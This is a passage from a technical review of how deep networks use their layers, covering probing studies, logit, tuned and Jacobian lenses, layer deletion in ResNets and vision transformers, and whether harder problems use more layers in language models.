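The expected layer is an average, so it doesn't show how widely a task's gains are spread across layers. If one task gains 10 points at layer 12, and another gains 5 points at layer 2 and 5 at layer 22, both have an expected layer of 12, though the second gains nothing there. This matters for BERT because Tenney and colleagues found that semantic information was spread over nearly all of its layers, while syntactic information was easier to localise.

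The gain formula also leaves out the starting score. Many words have only one possible part of speech, so a probe can label them correctly without any context. The expected layer for parts of speech therefore describes only the harder words that remain. A task may appear "early" because a little context is enough to settle most of those cases. Coreference often links words that are far apart, so the order of the tasks could reflect the range of context they need as much as how abstract they are.

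The order did not hold for every sentence. In one about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. In later layers they identified it as the thing being "smoked", and after that they relabelled it as an organisation, meaning the team. A strict pipeline would have settled the type of name before its role in the sentence. Tenney and colleagues also caution that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it.

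Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined this work in 2022 and found the evidence for a pipeline-like separation inconclusive. They built a probe that also accounted for a token's position in the sentence, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed, and found stronger regularities than those tied to depth. They accept that BERT's internal structure reflects linguistic structure, but doubt that layers are the best way to describe it. The order from syntax to semantics is therefore a tendency in certain averages, and is much less well established than the rise in class accuracy in ResNet-50.

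### Words and grammar in decoder models

Most current language models are decoders, in which each token can draw only on the text before it. Li and Subramani probed 25 models, 21 of them decoders, for a word's base form (such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). Together, the tests covered English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish.

Linear probes could identify inflection at every depth, with about 90 to 100% accuracy in English. Selectivity across the languages was mostly 40 to 60 points. Accuracy for the base form started at 80 to 100% in English and fell with depth, though less in the larger decoders. The steepest fall was in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. The general decline fits Feucht and colleagues' finding that probes soon can no longer identify the individual tokens in a name.

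Selectivity for the base form was close to zero everywhere. Li and Subramani conclude that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations. But their control makes low selectivity hard to avoid. A word such as "walked" nearly determines its base form, so a probe can learn base forms by the same memorisation that solves the control. The early layers clearly preserve which word it is, but the test can't show whether they also group "walk" with "walked".

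Identifying a word's base form is also harder than identifying its inflection, because there are far more base forms than inflections. Many errors involved rare words. Li and Subramani acknowledge that difficulty could explain part of the gap.

They also tried changing a word's inflection inside the model by adding the average activation difference between "-ing" and "-ed" words to the word's activations. This usually worked, but they judged success by whether their probe's output changed. The experiment therefore shows that a few directions control the probe's output, but not whether the model's own predictions depend on them.

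Li and Subramani did not test semantic roles or coreference, so their study can't show whether decoders follow BERT's order. It does count against a simple version of the pipeline in which grammar belongs to the early layers, because tense is about as easy to read near the output as near the input. Tense may stay readable because it still limits which words can come next.

### Three lenses

A lens asks which token the activations at a layer point towards, using the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens is the simplest:

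logit lens = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the residual stream at one layer, norm is the rescaling step before the output, and W is the model's output matrix. *interpreting GPT* gives an example where GPT-2 has to continue "We train GPT-3, an aut". The top token is "oreceptor" partway through the model and later becomes the correct ending, "oregressive". The post suggests that the lens works because each layer adds to a shared vector and training discourages large weights. Both favour many small changes in a common format over a few drastic ones.

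The format does change in some models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 in an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. The lens was also biased, and its probabilities for GPT-Neo, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

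Their tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer:

tuned lens = softmax(W · norm(A·h + b))

Belrose and colleagues fit the matrix A and the vector b so that the result matches the model's final probabilities. An ordinary probe is trained to predict the token that came next in the text, so it could learn things the model itself had missed. Training to match the model's probabilities doesn't reward this. Belrose and colleagues also deleted the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens, and this tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

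With the tuned lens, predictions tend to converge smoothly on the model's final output, and GPT-Neo gives readable predictions well before layer 21. A sudden improvement in the logit lens's predictions partway through a model can therefore come from a change in the format of the hidden states rather than from the prediction forming at that point.

The tuned lens has the opposite weakness. It learns whatever correlates with the final answer, so it can skip over intermediate steps. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*:

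Jacobian lens = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

J = average of ∂(final vector at position t′) / ∂(vector at this layer, position t), for t′ ≥ t

If raising one entry of the residual stream by 0.1 raises an entry of the final vector by 0.14 on one prompt and by 0.06 on another, the average rise is 0.1, so the matching entry of J is 1. The researchers averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later positions. The lens therefore shows which words a vector tends to make the model produce, whether as the next token or later.

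An invented example with only three tokens shows how the lenses can disagree. A prompt asks for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and the model has worked out "France" but not yet "Paris". The final vector has three entries, which are the scores for "France", "Paris" and "the". At the middle layer, the vector is (0, 0, 2), because this layer happens to store "France" in the third entry. When that entry is large, the model usually ends up predicting "Paris". Nudging it alone mostly makes "France" more likely. Leaving out the rescaling step:

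| Lens | What it does to (0, 0, 2) | Scores for France, Paris, the | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Leaves it unchanged | 0, 0, 2 | "the", 79% |
| Tuned | Moves the third entry to the second | 0, 2, 0 | "Paris", 79% |
| Jacobian | Moves the third entry to the first | 2, 0, 0 | "France", 79% |

The logit lens decodes intermediate layers as if they were in the final layer's format, so its readout is wrong where the format differs. The tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction from an intermediate layer, while the Jacobian lens shows the intermediate concept represented there. A claim that a prediction "appears at layer 20" therefore means little unless we know which lens was used.

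### Early guesses and later refinement

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to follow predictions through four models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in Wikipedia, such as "the" and "of", compared with only 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early top predictions had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine", in which early layers predict common tokens and later layers replace them as information from the context builds up.

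The early predictions of common tokens may come from the tuned lens rather than the model. If an early vector contains little information about the next token, a tuned lens can best match the final probabilities by favouring common tokens. To check whether the lens had an artificial bias, Gupta and colleagues trained versions of it that learned from the most frequent token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early layers. This is good evidence that early activations don't contain enough information for a better prediction, but not that the model itself makes a guess and later revises it.

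The same problem affects their claim that easier tokens need fewer layers. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the lens's top token at about layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. But a lens whose top token was "the" at every early layer, regardless of the input, would also be correct early for every "the".

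Their results for facts are harder to dismiss this way. When Pythia-6.9B gave a three-token answer such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is much easier to predict. Single-token answers appeared at around layer 15, well before the first token of a longer answer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a longer answer requires the model to anticipate the later tokens. But tokenizers tend to give common names a single token, so those answers may appear earlier because they are more common in the training data.

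*interpreting GPT* gives a counterexample to the idea that simple tasks finish early. The text contains "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". Copying "plasma" from earlier in the text should be easy and is not an abstract operation, but the word becomes GPT-2's top token only in the very last layers.

Gupta and colleagues' best causal evidence comes from questions with fixed options. On a multiple-choice exam, the letters A to D usually rose to the top of the ranking within the first half of the model, and the model chose between them later. To test this without a lens, the researchers took activations from a different task, in which the model labels a film review "positive" or "negative", and inserted them at the same layer while it answered an exam question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative"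 when they did it at a later one. The model therefore settles the kind of answer after the early layers, by some point in the middle. This is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' failure to find deeper processing for harder problems, because a model can settle the format before the answer without using more layers for harder questions.

### Unspoken concepts in the middle layers

The Anthropic researchers applied the Jacobian lens mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one prompt, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in its earlier readable layers, then the intermediate result, "nine", and then the answer, "seven". In the final layers it showed "edly", the token the model was about to write. The readout therefore seems to follow two sequential steps of a calculation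 that does not appear in the text.

The Anthropic researchers divide the model into three regions. They took readings at 25 evenly spaced depths, expressed as percentages.

| Depth | What the Jacobian lens shows |
|---|---|
| Up to about 38% | Noisy, mostly meaningless tokens |
| About 38% to 92% | Concepts that persist across neighbouring tokens |
| Above about 92% | The token the model is about to produce |

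Several statistics support these boundaries. The lens almost never identified the model's next token in the early layers, improved slowly through the middle layers, and improved steeply in the last few. The excess kurtosis of its scores was near zero in the first third of the layers, so no small group of words stood out. Its top token was more likely to stay the same from one position to the next in the middle layers than at either end, which suggests that the middle layers reflect a topic or an ongoing task more than a response to each word.

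These statistics all come from the lens itself, and the researchers point out that the early noise may be a fault of the method. The early layers do contain information, since Li and Subramani could read words and their inflections there in other models. The Jacobian lens detects only content that already tends to affect what the model writes.

One experiment located the first boundary without the lens, at least for country names. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture, so a 60:40 mixture gave activations between those for the two countries. From about 38% depth, the activations were close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly when the proportions crossed a threshold.

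The paper calls the middle region a workspace, after a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a small selection of its information to many separate processes. The selection in Claude is also small, with about 25 of the lens's word directions active at once. These never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the middle layers represent lies outside them. Removing the most active directions at each position made multi-step reasoning much worse but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

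This broadly agrees with the four-stage account and with the finding that middle layers often give the best general-purpose summaries of a text. But the last boundary is later in the Jacobian lens readouts, where the next token dominates only near the end. Lad and colleagues put the start of prediction ensembling at about the midpoint. Part of the difference may come from the lens, which detects words the model might write at any later point.

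The lens may not work on every model. In an independent test against the logit lens, it was worse at finding the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. It was also worse at finding tokens up to five places ahead, which should have been its strength. Changing one setting improved its rankings at early layers about twentyfold, but the logit lens still did better.

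The test used at most 150 text sequences to fit the Jacobian lens, compared with Anthropic's thousand prompts. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test didn't include a search for unspoken intermediate ideas, which are the main reason for using the Jacobian lens. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that small models have the three regions found in Claude.

### Class readouts in vision transformers

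The logit lens has a direct counterpart in image models. A ViT trained to classify photographs usually carries an extra "class token" alongside the image patches, and the output step turns that token's final vector into a score for each category. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied this step at every layer, to the patches as well as the class token. They scored each result by the rank of the correct category:

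identifiability = 1 − (number of categories ranked above the correct one ÷ number of categories)

In all seven ViTs tested, the average score rose over the layers for both the patches and the class token, so by this measure class information builds up gradually. But a patch can score high without ranking the correct category near the top. With 1,000 categories, a patch that ranks the correct one 101st still scores 0.9. At the last layer of ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model, 61% of patches ranked the correct category first.

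Vilas and colleagues found that the correct category climbs the ranking through much of the network, but the strongest updates come late. In most of the models, the MLPs pushed patches towards the correct category mainly around the second-to-last layer. Attention made weaker contributions, but it made them earlier and to more patches.

When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between patches in ViT-B/32, the share of patches that ranked the correct category first fell from 61% to 0.12%. Without the block, the share was 56% for patches showing only the background and 72% for patches showing the object. When the researchers removed the object from the input, 39% of the background patches still identified its category. A patch can therefore score high for a class without containing any part of the object, because some of the class information comes from the object's usual surroundings.

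The ViTs show nothing like the switch from "seven" to "edly" in Claude, as expected for models that output a category instead of a literal token.

Vilas and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on ViT-B/32. At some inner layers, these identified the category more accurately than the model's own output step did. They then removed patches from the input in order of their probe scores, but the scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's answer. Their own method did, but it had an advantage because it ranked patches by how much extra attention to each would help the class token, which is already an estimate of influence. The comparison is good evidence that a patch from which a probe can read the category may have little effect on the answer. It doesn't show that a class readout alone would identify the important patches any better than the probes did.

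## Removing, reordering and reusing layers

Probe accuracy rises steadily through a ResNet-50, which fits both a feature hierarchy and iterative refinement. Deleting a block is a better way to tell them apart. In a hierarchy, the damage should spread to every later block, while under refinement the network's estimate should get only a little worse. Researchers tried this on image networks in 2016.

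### Deleting blocks from a residual network

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One was a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. The other was a 15-layer version of VGG, a plain CNN in which each layer's output replaces its input. They then deleted one block or layer at a time, without further training.

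Deleting any one layer reduced VGG's accuracy to chance. In the ResNet, most deletions made no noticeable difference, but deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image grid did modest harm. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

When Veit and colleagues deleted several of the ResNet's blocks at once, its error rose smoothly with the number deleted. The intact network misclassified about 6% of images. With ten blocks missing, the error was still only around 20%, but with twenty missing, performance dropped severely. They also swapped random pairs of blocks, which can put a late operation before an early one, and the error again rose smoothly with the amount of reordering.

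A ResNet that tolerates all this cannot be a strict feature hierarchy with one level per block. But VGG's collapse is weaker evidence of a hierarchy in VGG than it seems. In a plain network, the seventh channel of one layer may be unrelated to the seventh channel of the next. A layer that only shuffled the channels would do no useful work, yet deleting it would ruin the network because every later layer would receive its inputs in the wrong places. The additions in a ResNet keep the channels aligned from block to block. The comparison therefore shows that a ResNet's blocks share a format and VGG's layers don't, but not whether each layer builds a new level of features.

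### Counting the paths

Veit and colleagues explain the ResNet's tolerance by writing out what the additions do. With two blocks, f₁ and f₂, and an input x:

output = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

With two residual blocks, information can pass through both, either one alone, or neither, which makes four paths. Each additional block doubles the number, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths, about 18 quadrillion. Deleting one block removes half of them. Deleting ten leaves 2⁴⁴, about 17.6 trillion, or one path in 1,024, though the paper incorrectly gives the remaining fraction as roughly one in a million. In a plain network, every path runs through every layer, so deleting any one layer breaks them all.

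The losses fall mostly on long paths, because a path survives only if none of its blocks is missing. After d deletions, the share of paths through x blocks that survive is:

share = ways to choose x blocks from the remaining 54 − d ÷ ways to choose x blocks from all 54

| Blocks on the path | Surviving after 10 deletions | Surviving after 20 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 63% |
| 5 | 34% | 9% |
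| 10 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 0.04% | Almost none |

Most paths go through about 27 blocks, so nearly all of them disappear after ten deletions. Veit and colleagues say the network still works because it depends mainly on short paths. They estimated how much of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights during training, reaches the first layer along paths of each length. Almost all of it arrived along paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then trained a new ResNet with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch of images, which reduced the average path to 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, but the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that a deep ResNet behaves like an ensemble, a large group of shallower networks whose outputs are combined.

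The paths are not really separate networks, though. Each block is nonlinear, so f₂(x + f₁(x)) is not the sum of f₂(x) and f₂(f₁(x)), and the second block always responds to a mixture of x and f₁(x). Counting paths also gives the same answer whichever block is missing, so it cannot explain why the blocks that shrink the grid matter more. It also does not explain how a block can still work when its input has changed.

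### Several blocks, one level of features

That last problem led Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber to a different explanation later in 2016, in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. Engineers divide a ResNet into stages, and all blocks in a stage work on a grid of the same size with the same number of channels. The grid shrinks and the number of channels grows from one stage to the next. Greff and colleagues propose that a stage's first block makes a rough estimate of one level of features and that the remaining blocks refine it, so a new level begins only at the next stage.

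An invented example shows why such a network would tolerate deletion. Suppose an estimate starts out wrong by 16 and each of four blocks halves the error, leaving a final error of 1. Deleting any one block raises the final error to 2, and swapping blocks doesn't change it. After a deletion, the later blocks still receive the kind of input they normally get, only slightly less accurate.

Greff and colleagues state the idea as a condition on each feature:

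average of (value after block k − final value) = 0

The values from early blocks may be wrong on particular images, but they should not be consistently too high or too low, so the amount each block adds must average zero. This was tested by running 5,000 ImageNet photographs through a ResNet-50. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the early blocks gave values that were too low.

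Both results are consistent with refinement but could occur without it. Greff and colleagues say that batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a ResNet's convolutions, could keep the average addition near zero. If the final value is the stage's own output, the spread would shrink even if the additions were random, because a running total gets closer to its end point as fewer additions remain.

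Pictures of the features are more direct evidence. Greff and colleagues reproduce an example from Brian Chu and colleagues, who followed one filter through the three blocks of a ResNet-50's first stage. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated the filter most showed three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the top nine patches showed highlights. The filter had become more selective by taking in more of the surrounding image, but it still detected roughly the same thing.

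This account keeps the feature hierarchy but gives it far fewer levels. A ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks but only four stages. Greff and colleagues acknowledge that the deletion results do not strictly contradict a hierarchy of concepts, because a network may need many layers to compute one level. The results do contradict the common assumption that each layer is a level. By the end of 2016, vision researchers therefore had good reason to doubt that assumption, based on evidence from residual networks, which had become the dominant design in their field.

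### Swapping and reusing layers in vision transformers

If blocks within a stage refine the same features, they should be interchangeable with each other but not with blocks from other stages. Veit and colleagues could test only the first prediction in ResNets, because blocks from different stages work on grids of different sizes and only blocks with matching sizes can be swapped. The layers of a vision transformer all have the same shape, so any two can be swapped and both predictions can be tested.

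In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a widely used family of ViTs trained on images without labels. They measured how similar the activations of the base model's 12 layers are to each other and used this to group consecutive layers into phases. Replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved the model's accuracy, while replacing it with one from a different phase made its performance collapse. This is better evidence of distinct levels than the stages of a ResNet, because engineers chose the ResNet's stage boundaries but did not design the phases into DINOv2.

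Jacobs and colleagues then trained a single block, applied repeatedly, to replace a whole phase of layers. In the two-block version, one block runs seven times and the other five. They trained the blocks to reproduce the activations of every DINOv2 layer, because a copy that matched only the final output might compute it differently. To compare the models, they trained linear probes on the final activations for three tasks.

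| Model | Naming the object (accuracy) | Outlining objects (overlap score) | Judging distance (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reused blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Three reused blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| DINOv2, small | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2, base (the original) | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two blocks recover 96% of the original's accuracy at naming objects, and three recover 98%. They do less well on tasks that need information about every part of the image, where even the small DINOv2 beats them. A small learned adjustment also scales the blocks' outputs according to depth, so the blocks are not quite identical each time they run.

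In a control test, reused blocks could imitate untrained ViTs even better than trained ones, so some of the similarity between layers must come from the architecture rather than from training. The failure of swaps between phases is harder to attribute to the architecture.

Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained ViTs from scratch with only one block, applied repeatedly. A model that applied its block 12 times reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary ViT of the same width with 12 separate layers, and had a tenth as many weights. A larger version that applied its block 24 times came within 0.3 percentage points of its ordinary counterpart.

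In a narrower model, whose vectors have 384 entries instead of 768, reuse cost much more. Byra and colleagues kept the total at 12 steps and varied the number of separate blocks:

| Separate blocks | Times each block runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 68.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 72.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 75.4% |
| 4 | 3 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 2 | 78.1% |
| 12 | 1 | 78.2% |

Running the single block 18 times hardly helped, but widening the vectors did. A plausible reason is that a wide block has room for several operations and can use different ones at different steps. Byra and colleagues tested this by removing 60% of the directions in one of the block's weight matrices. Accuracy was about 54% when they chose a separate set of directions to keep for each step, and about 23% when they kept the same set at every step.

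A reused block can do different work at each step because its effect depends on the vector it receives. The success of reused blocks is therefore not enough to establish iterative refinement. Byra and colleagues generated images that strongly activate particular neurons and found that the same neuron responded most strongly to simple textures at early steps and to more structured patterns at later ones. The attention heads located the object best around the middle steps, while classification accuracy stayed low for about six steps and then rose sharply. A single repeated block can thus produce the familiar progression from simple to complex features without separate weights for each level, though this doesn't settle whether distinct levels exist.

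### Redundancy, repair and unfamiliar inputs

A network can still work after losing a layer for reasons that have little to do with refinement. Another layer may hold the same information, or later layers may compensate for the loss. In the second case, the deleted layer did useful work that the experiment doesn't detect.

Some evidence suggests that later layers can repair a disturbance. Jacobs and colleagues added a small random disturbance to the activations of the largest DINOv2 model and tracked them through the remaining layers. On average, the disturbed activations moved back towards their original path. Deleting a layer is a larger and less random change, so this doesn't prove that the same happens after a deletion. The cancelling between adjacent layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in language models could also hide the effect of a deletion. Neither study identifies which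 components would do the repairing.

Damage from deleting a layer does not prove that the layer carried information about the input. Suppose a layer adds the same fixed vector to every input, and all later layers have adapted to it during training. Without that layer, the later layers receive activations unlike any they received in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone.

Deleting a layer may do harm partly because later layers receive unfamiliar inputs. One way to check is to train the network with layers missing. Veit and colleagues repeated their deletions on a ResNet trained with stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training. It was only slightly more resilient than an ordinary ResNet, and the improvement seemed confined to the blocks that shrink the grid. Unfamiliar inputs therefore probably caused some of the harm from deleting those blocks. Deleting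 the other blocks did little harm even in the ordinary ResNet.

Average accuracy can also hide damage to specific abilities. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Andrey Gromov and colleagues, who found that removing half the layers of a language model had little effect on a broad multiple-choice exam but hurt performance on mathematics. Several other studies that skipped or reordered layers also found that mathematics suffered. Mathematics is where we would most expect a model to need the result of one step before starting the next, so a model may tolerate losing layers on most text and still depend on a sequence of layers for some tasks.

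### Do later layers of a language model build on earlier ones?

The models that Lad and colleagues tested also survived the loss of almost any single layer. To look for composition more directly, Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer of Llama 3.1 70B changes its behaviour when an earlier layer is missing:

dependence = size of (layer's usual addition − its addition with the earlier layer skipped) ÷ size of its usual addition

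Suppose a layer normally adds (3, 4) to the residual stream, but adds (3, 1) when an earlier layer is skipped. The difference is (0, 3), which has length 3, and the normal addition has length 5, so the dependence is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. If skipping the earlier layer didn't change what the later layer adds, the dependence would be zero.

Layers depended strongly on those in the first half of the model and much less on those in the second half, even though the late layers matter about as much to the current prediction. The late layers therefore seem to contribute without building much on each other, which fits iterative refinement, or even a simple sum of separate contributions, much better than a hierarchy. The strong dependence in the first half is compatible with composition, but refinement would also produce it, because a layer that corrects an estimate has to respond to the estimate it receives.

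A variant of the measurement removes the skipped layer's contribution from one later layer's input at a time, so that the effect cannot spread through the layers in between. It revealed a few pairs of layers, often far apart, in which one directly uses the other's output at a later token, as induction heads do. Composition therefore occurs in scattered places rather than from each layer to the next.

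Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a model carries out the steps of a calculation in order through its layers. In a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the vector at one token and one layer with an average vector and checked whether the answer changed. If the model worked through a sum from left to right, the first numbers should stop mattering after a few layers, and the last ones should matter until later. In their arithmetic example, every number mattered until about the middle of the model. This is surprising because the circuit for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly has successive steps. Both findings can hold, since a few steps in a fixed order would fit into the first half of a model whether the problem is easy or hard.

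Protein language models, which learn from chains of amino acids instead of text, show a similar pattern. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied these measurements to 26 of them. In most, skipping a late layer had little effect on what the layers after it computed at other positions in the chain. The pattern was usually clearer in larger models. It also appeared in models trained to fill in missing amino acids, so training to predict the next token cannot be its only cause. In the ESM3 family, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mainly the earliest ones.

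### Do harder problems use more layers?

Csordás and colleagues found no sign that language models use their later layers more for problems that need more steps than for easy text. They measured this with the average layer number, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, but used only 20 questions at each level of difficulty.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. "Effective depth" is the point at which a model seems to switch from composing features to refining its prediction. They located it in three ways: where layers stop erasing what is in the residual stream and begin to strengthen it, where the logit lens has closed half of its largest gap to the final prediction, and where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final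 five. For the 14-billion-weight base model, the results as a share of total depth were:

| Measure | Everyday situations | Grade-school maths | Maths competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing to strengthening | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| Half the gap closed | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| Top five tokens overlap | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth hardly changes with problem difficulty. They also found no increase in effective depth in models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Such models may solve harder problems by producing more intermediate text, since each new token gives them another pass through all the layers, rather than by doing more within a single pass.

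The choice of measure makes a far bigger difference than the choice of task. A model that switches at 58% of its depth seems to underuse many of its layers, but one that switches at 96% does not. The two measures based on the logit lens mostly show when the residual stream comes close to the output, which need not be when composition ends. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the halfway point came at 7% of depth on grade-school maths and at 75% and 89% on the other two tasks. Averages over tasks this different could easily hide a moderate change in the number of layers used.

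*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose difficulty the researchers could control exactly. The model reads a short story about a family and must complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In the easiest stories, the model combines two relationships. For example, if John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The hardest stories in the main test require combining ten relationships. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to find it in one pass.

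In most of the smaller models, the logit lens began to show correct answers at the same layer for all stories. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answers to easier stories appeared several layers earlier. This suggests that harder stories need more steps, but an answer the model is less confident in may also take more layers to reach the top of the ranking, even when the model began computing it at the same depth.

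Curth and colleagues therefore also traced how information about relationships moved through the model. They changed one relationship in a story, for instance from "brother" to "father", and ran the model on the new version, replacing the vector at one token and one layer with the one from the original story. If the original answer returned, that vector must have held the information needed to produce it. In longer stories, information about a relationship generally began to spread to other tokens at an earlier layer. It also reached the final token earlier in longer stories about brothers and sisters, but not in longer stories with more varied relationships. So the models did handle long chains of relationships differently, but partly by starting earlier, and a measure of how late a model works would miss this.

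Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models in two ways on stories about family relationships. When they adjusted all the weights, correct answers appeared at later layers for harder stories, especially in the larger models. These models lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories longer than any in training. When the researchers made only limited changes to the attention weights, the models kept their general abilities and coped with longer stories. Answers then appeared at similar depths for all stories, although information about the relationships still spread over more layers when the chain of relationships was longer.

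Csordás and colleagues saw something similar in a few maths examples. Small transformers trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, but a Llama model fine-tuned on maths mostly did not. Transformers can evidently learn to use depth in proportion to difficulty, but models trained on general text do so only weakly, perhaps because the same layers must also handle everything else the model does.

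### What additional layers contribute

Deeper language models do predict text better, so the extra layers must be good for something. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three possibilities:

- Compositional assembly: each layer builds more abstract features from those before it, as in a feature hierarchy.
- Procedural assembly: the layers follow a smooth path from input to output, and a deeper model takes smaller steps.
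- Ensemble averaging: many layers attempt roughly the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

To test for compositional assembly, in which layers build successive levels of abstraction, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns a token's vector. If layers worked this way, simple tokens should be finished early and their vectors should stop turning. In Pythia 410M, only 0.4% of tokens did this, mostly the first tokens of documents. The rest turned by similar small angles at every middle layer. In deeper models those angles were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, as if the same total change had been divided among more layers. The first and last layers made large turns in models of every depth. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers do not work by compositional assembly. However, an angle measures only how much a layer changes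 a vector, and a small turn could still add a new feature.

The other two possibilities predict different benefits from extra depth. Suppose a model has n layers, and each contributes 1/n of the whole transformation with an independent error. The error in each contribution is then about 1/n. Independent errors partly cancel, so n of them add up to √n times the size of one:

total error ≈ √n × 1/n = 1/√n

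Near the best possible prediction, the loss (the penalty for bad predictions) grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth falls as 1/n. If the layers follow a smooth path instead, each step's error is about 1/n², and by the same reasoning this part of the loss falls as 1/n³. Doubling the number of layers would halve this part of the loss under averaging and cut it to an eighth on a smooth path.

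Liu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and amount of training data to about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of language models. The depth term fell with the number of layers, n, as 1/n raised to the power 1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3 in the power. This is close to the 1 expected from averaging and far from 3. But in their experiments with small artificial networks, a smooth path also gave a power near 1 when training was incomplete. They also prefer averaging because successive layers in real models turn the vector in nearly unrelated directions, whereas neighbouring steps along a smooth path should point roughly the same way. Layers that were writing different new features would also be expected to turn it in unrelated directions, so the case against composition still rests mainly on how evenly the work is spread across layers. Liu and colleagues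 accept that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

They also allow for a weaker form of hierarchy, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging takes place within each group. In one experiment, they gave Pythia 12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that it could no longer answer "Seattle". They then restored one uncorrupted vector at a time. Restoring vectors in two groups of layers brought the answer back. The earlier group seemed to retrieve what the model had stored about the Space Needle, and the later one seemed to select the city once the model had processed "downtown". Within each group, the effect fluctuated from layer to layer, as it might if many layers held overlapping parts of the same knowledge. This is a single prompt, but the result closely resembles Greff and colleagues' proposal that ResNets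 have a few levels in a fixed order, each spread over many layers that do similar work.

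## Changing the architecture or the training objective

Removing one layer ruins the accuracy of VGG but barely affects that of ResNet, another image classifier. Some of the apparent contrast between vision and language may therefore come from a network's architecture rather than its data. The usual comparison is between a CNN that names the object in a photograph and a transformer that predicts the next token of a text. These networks differ in architecture, training objective and type of data, any of which could explain a difference between their layers. To find out which matters, researchers have trained transformers on photographs, trained image models to predict pixels, and given vision models text as input.

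### Two architectures trained on the same images

Raghu and colleagues compared ResNets with ViTs that had learned to label the same images, a Google collection called JFT-300M. With the data and the objective fixed, what remains is mostly the architecture. They could not compare the networks neuron by neuron, because the layers have different numbers of neurons in no particular order. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same images:

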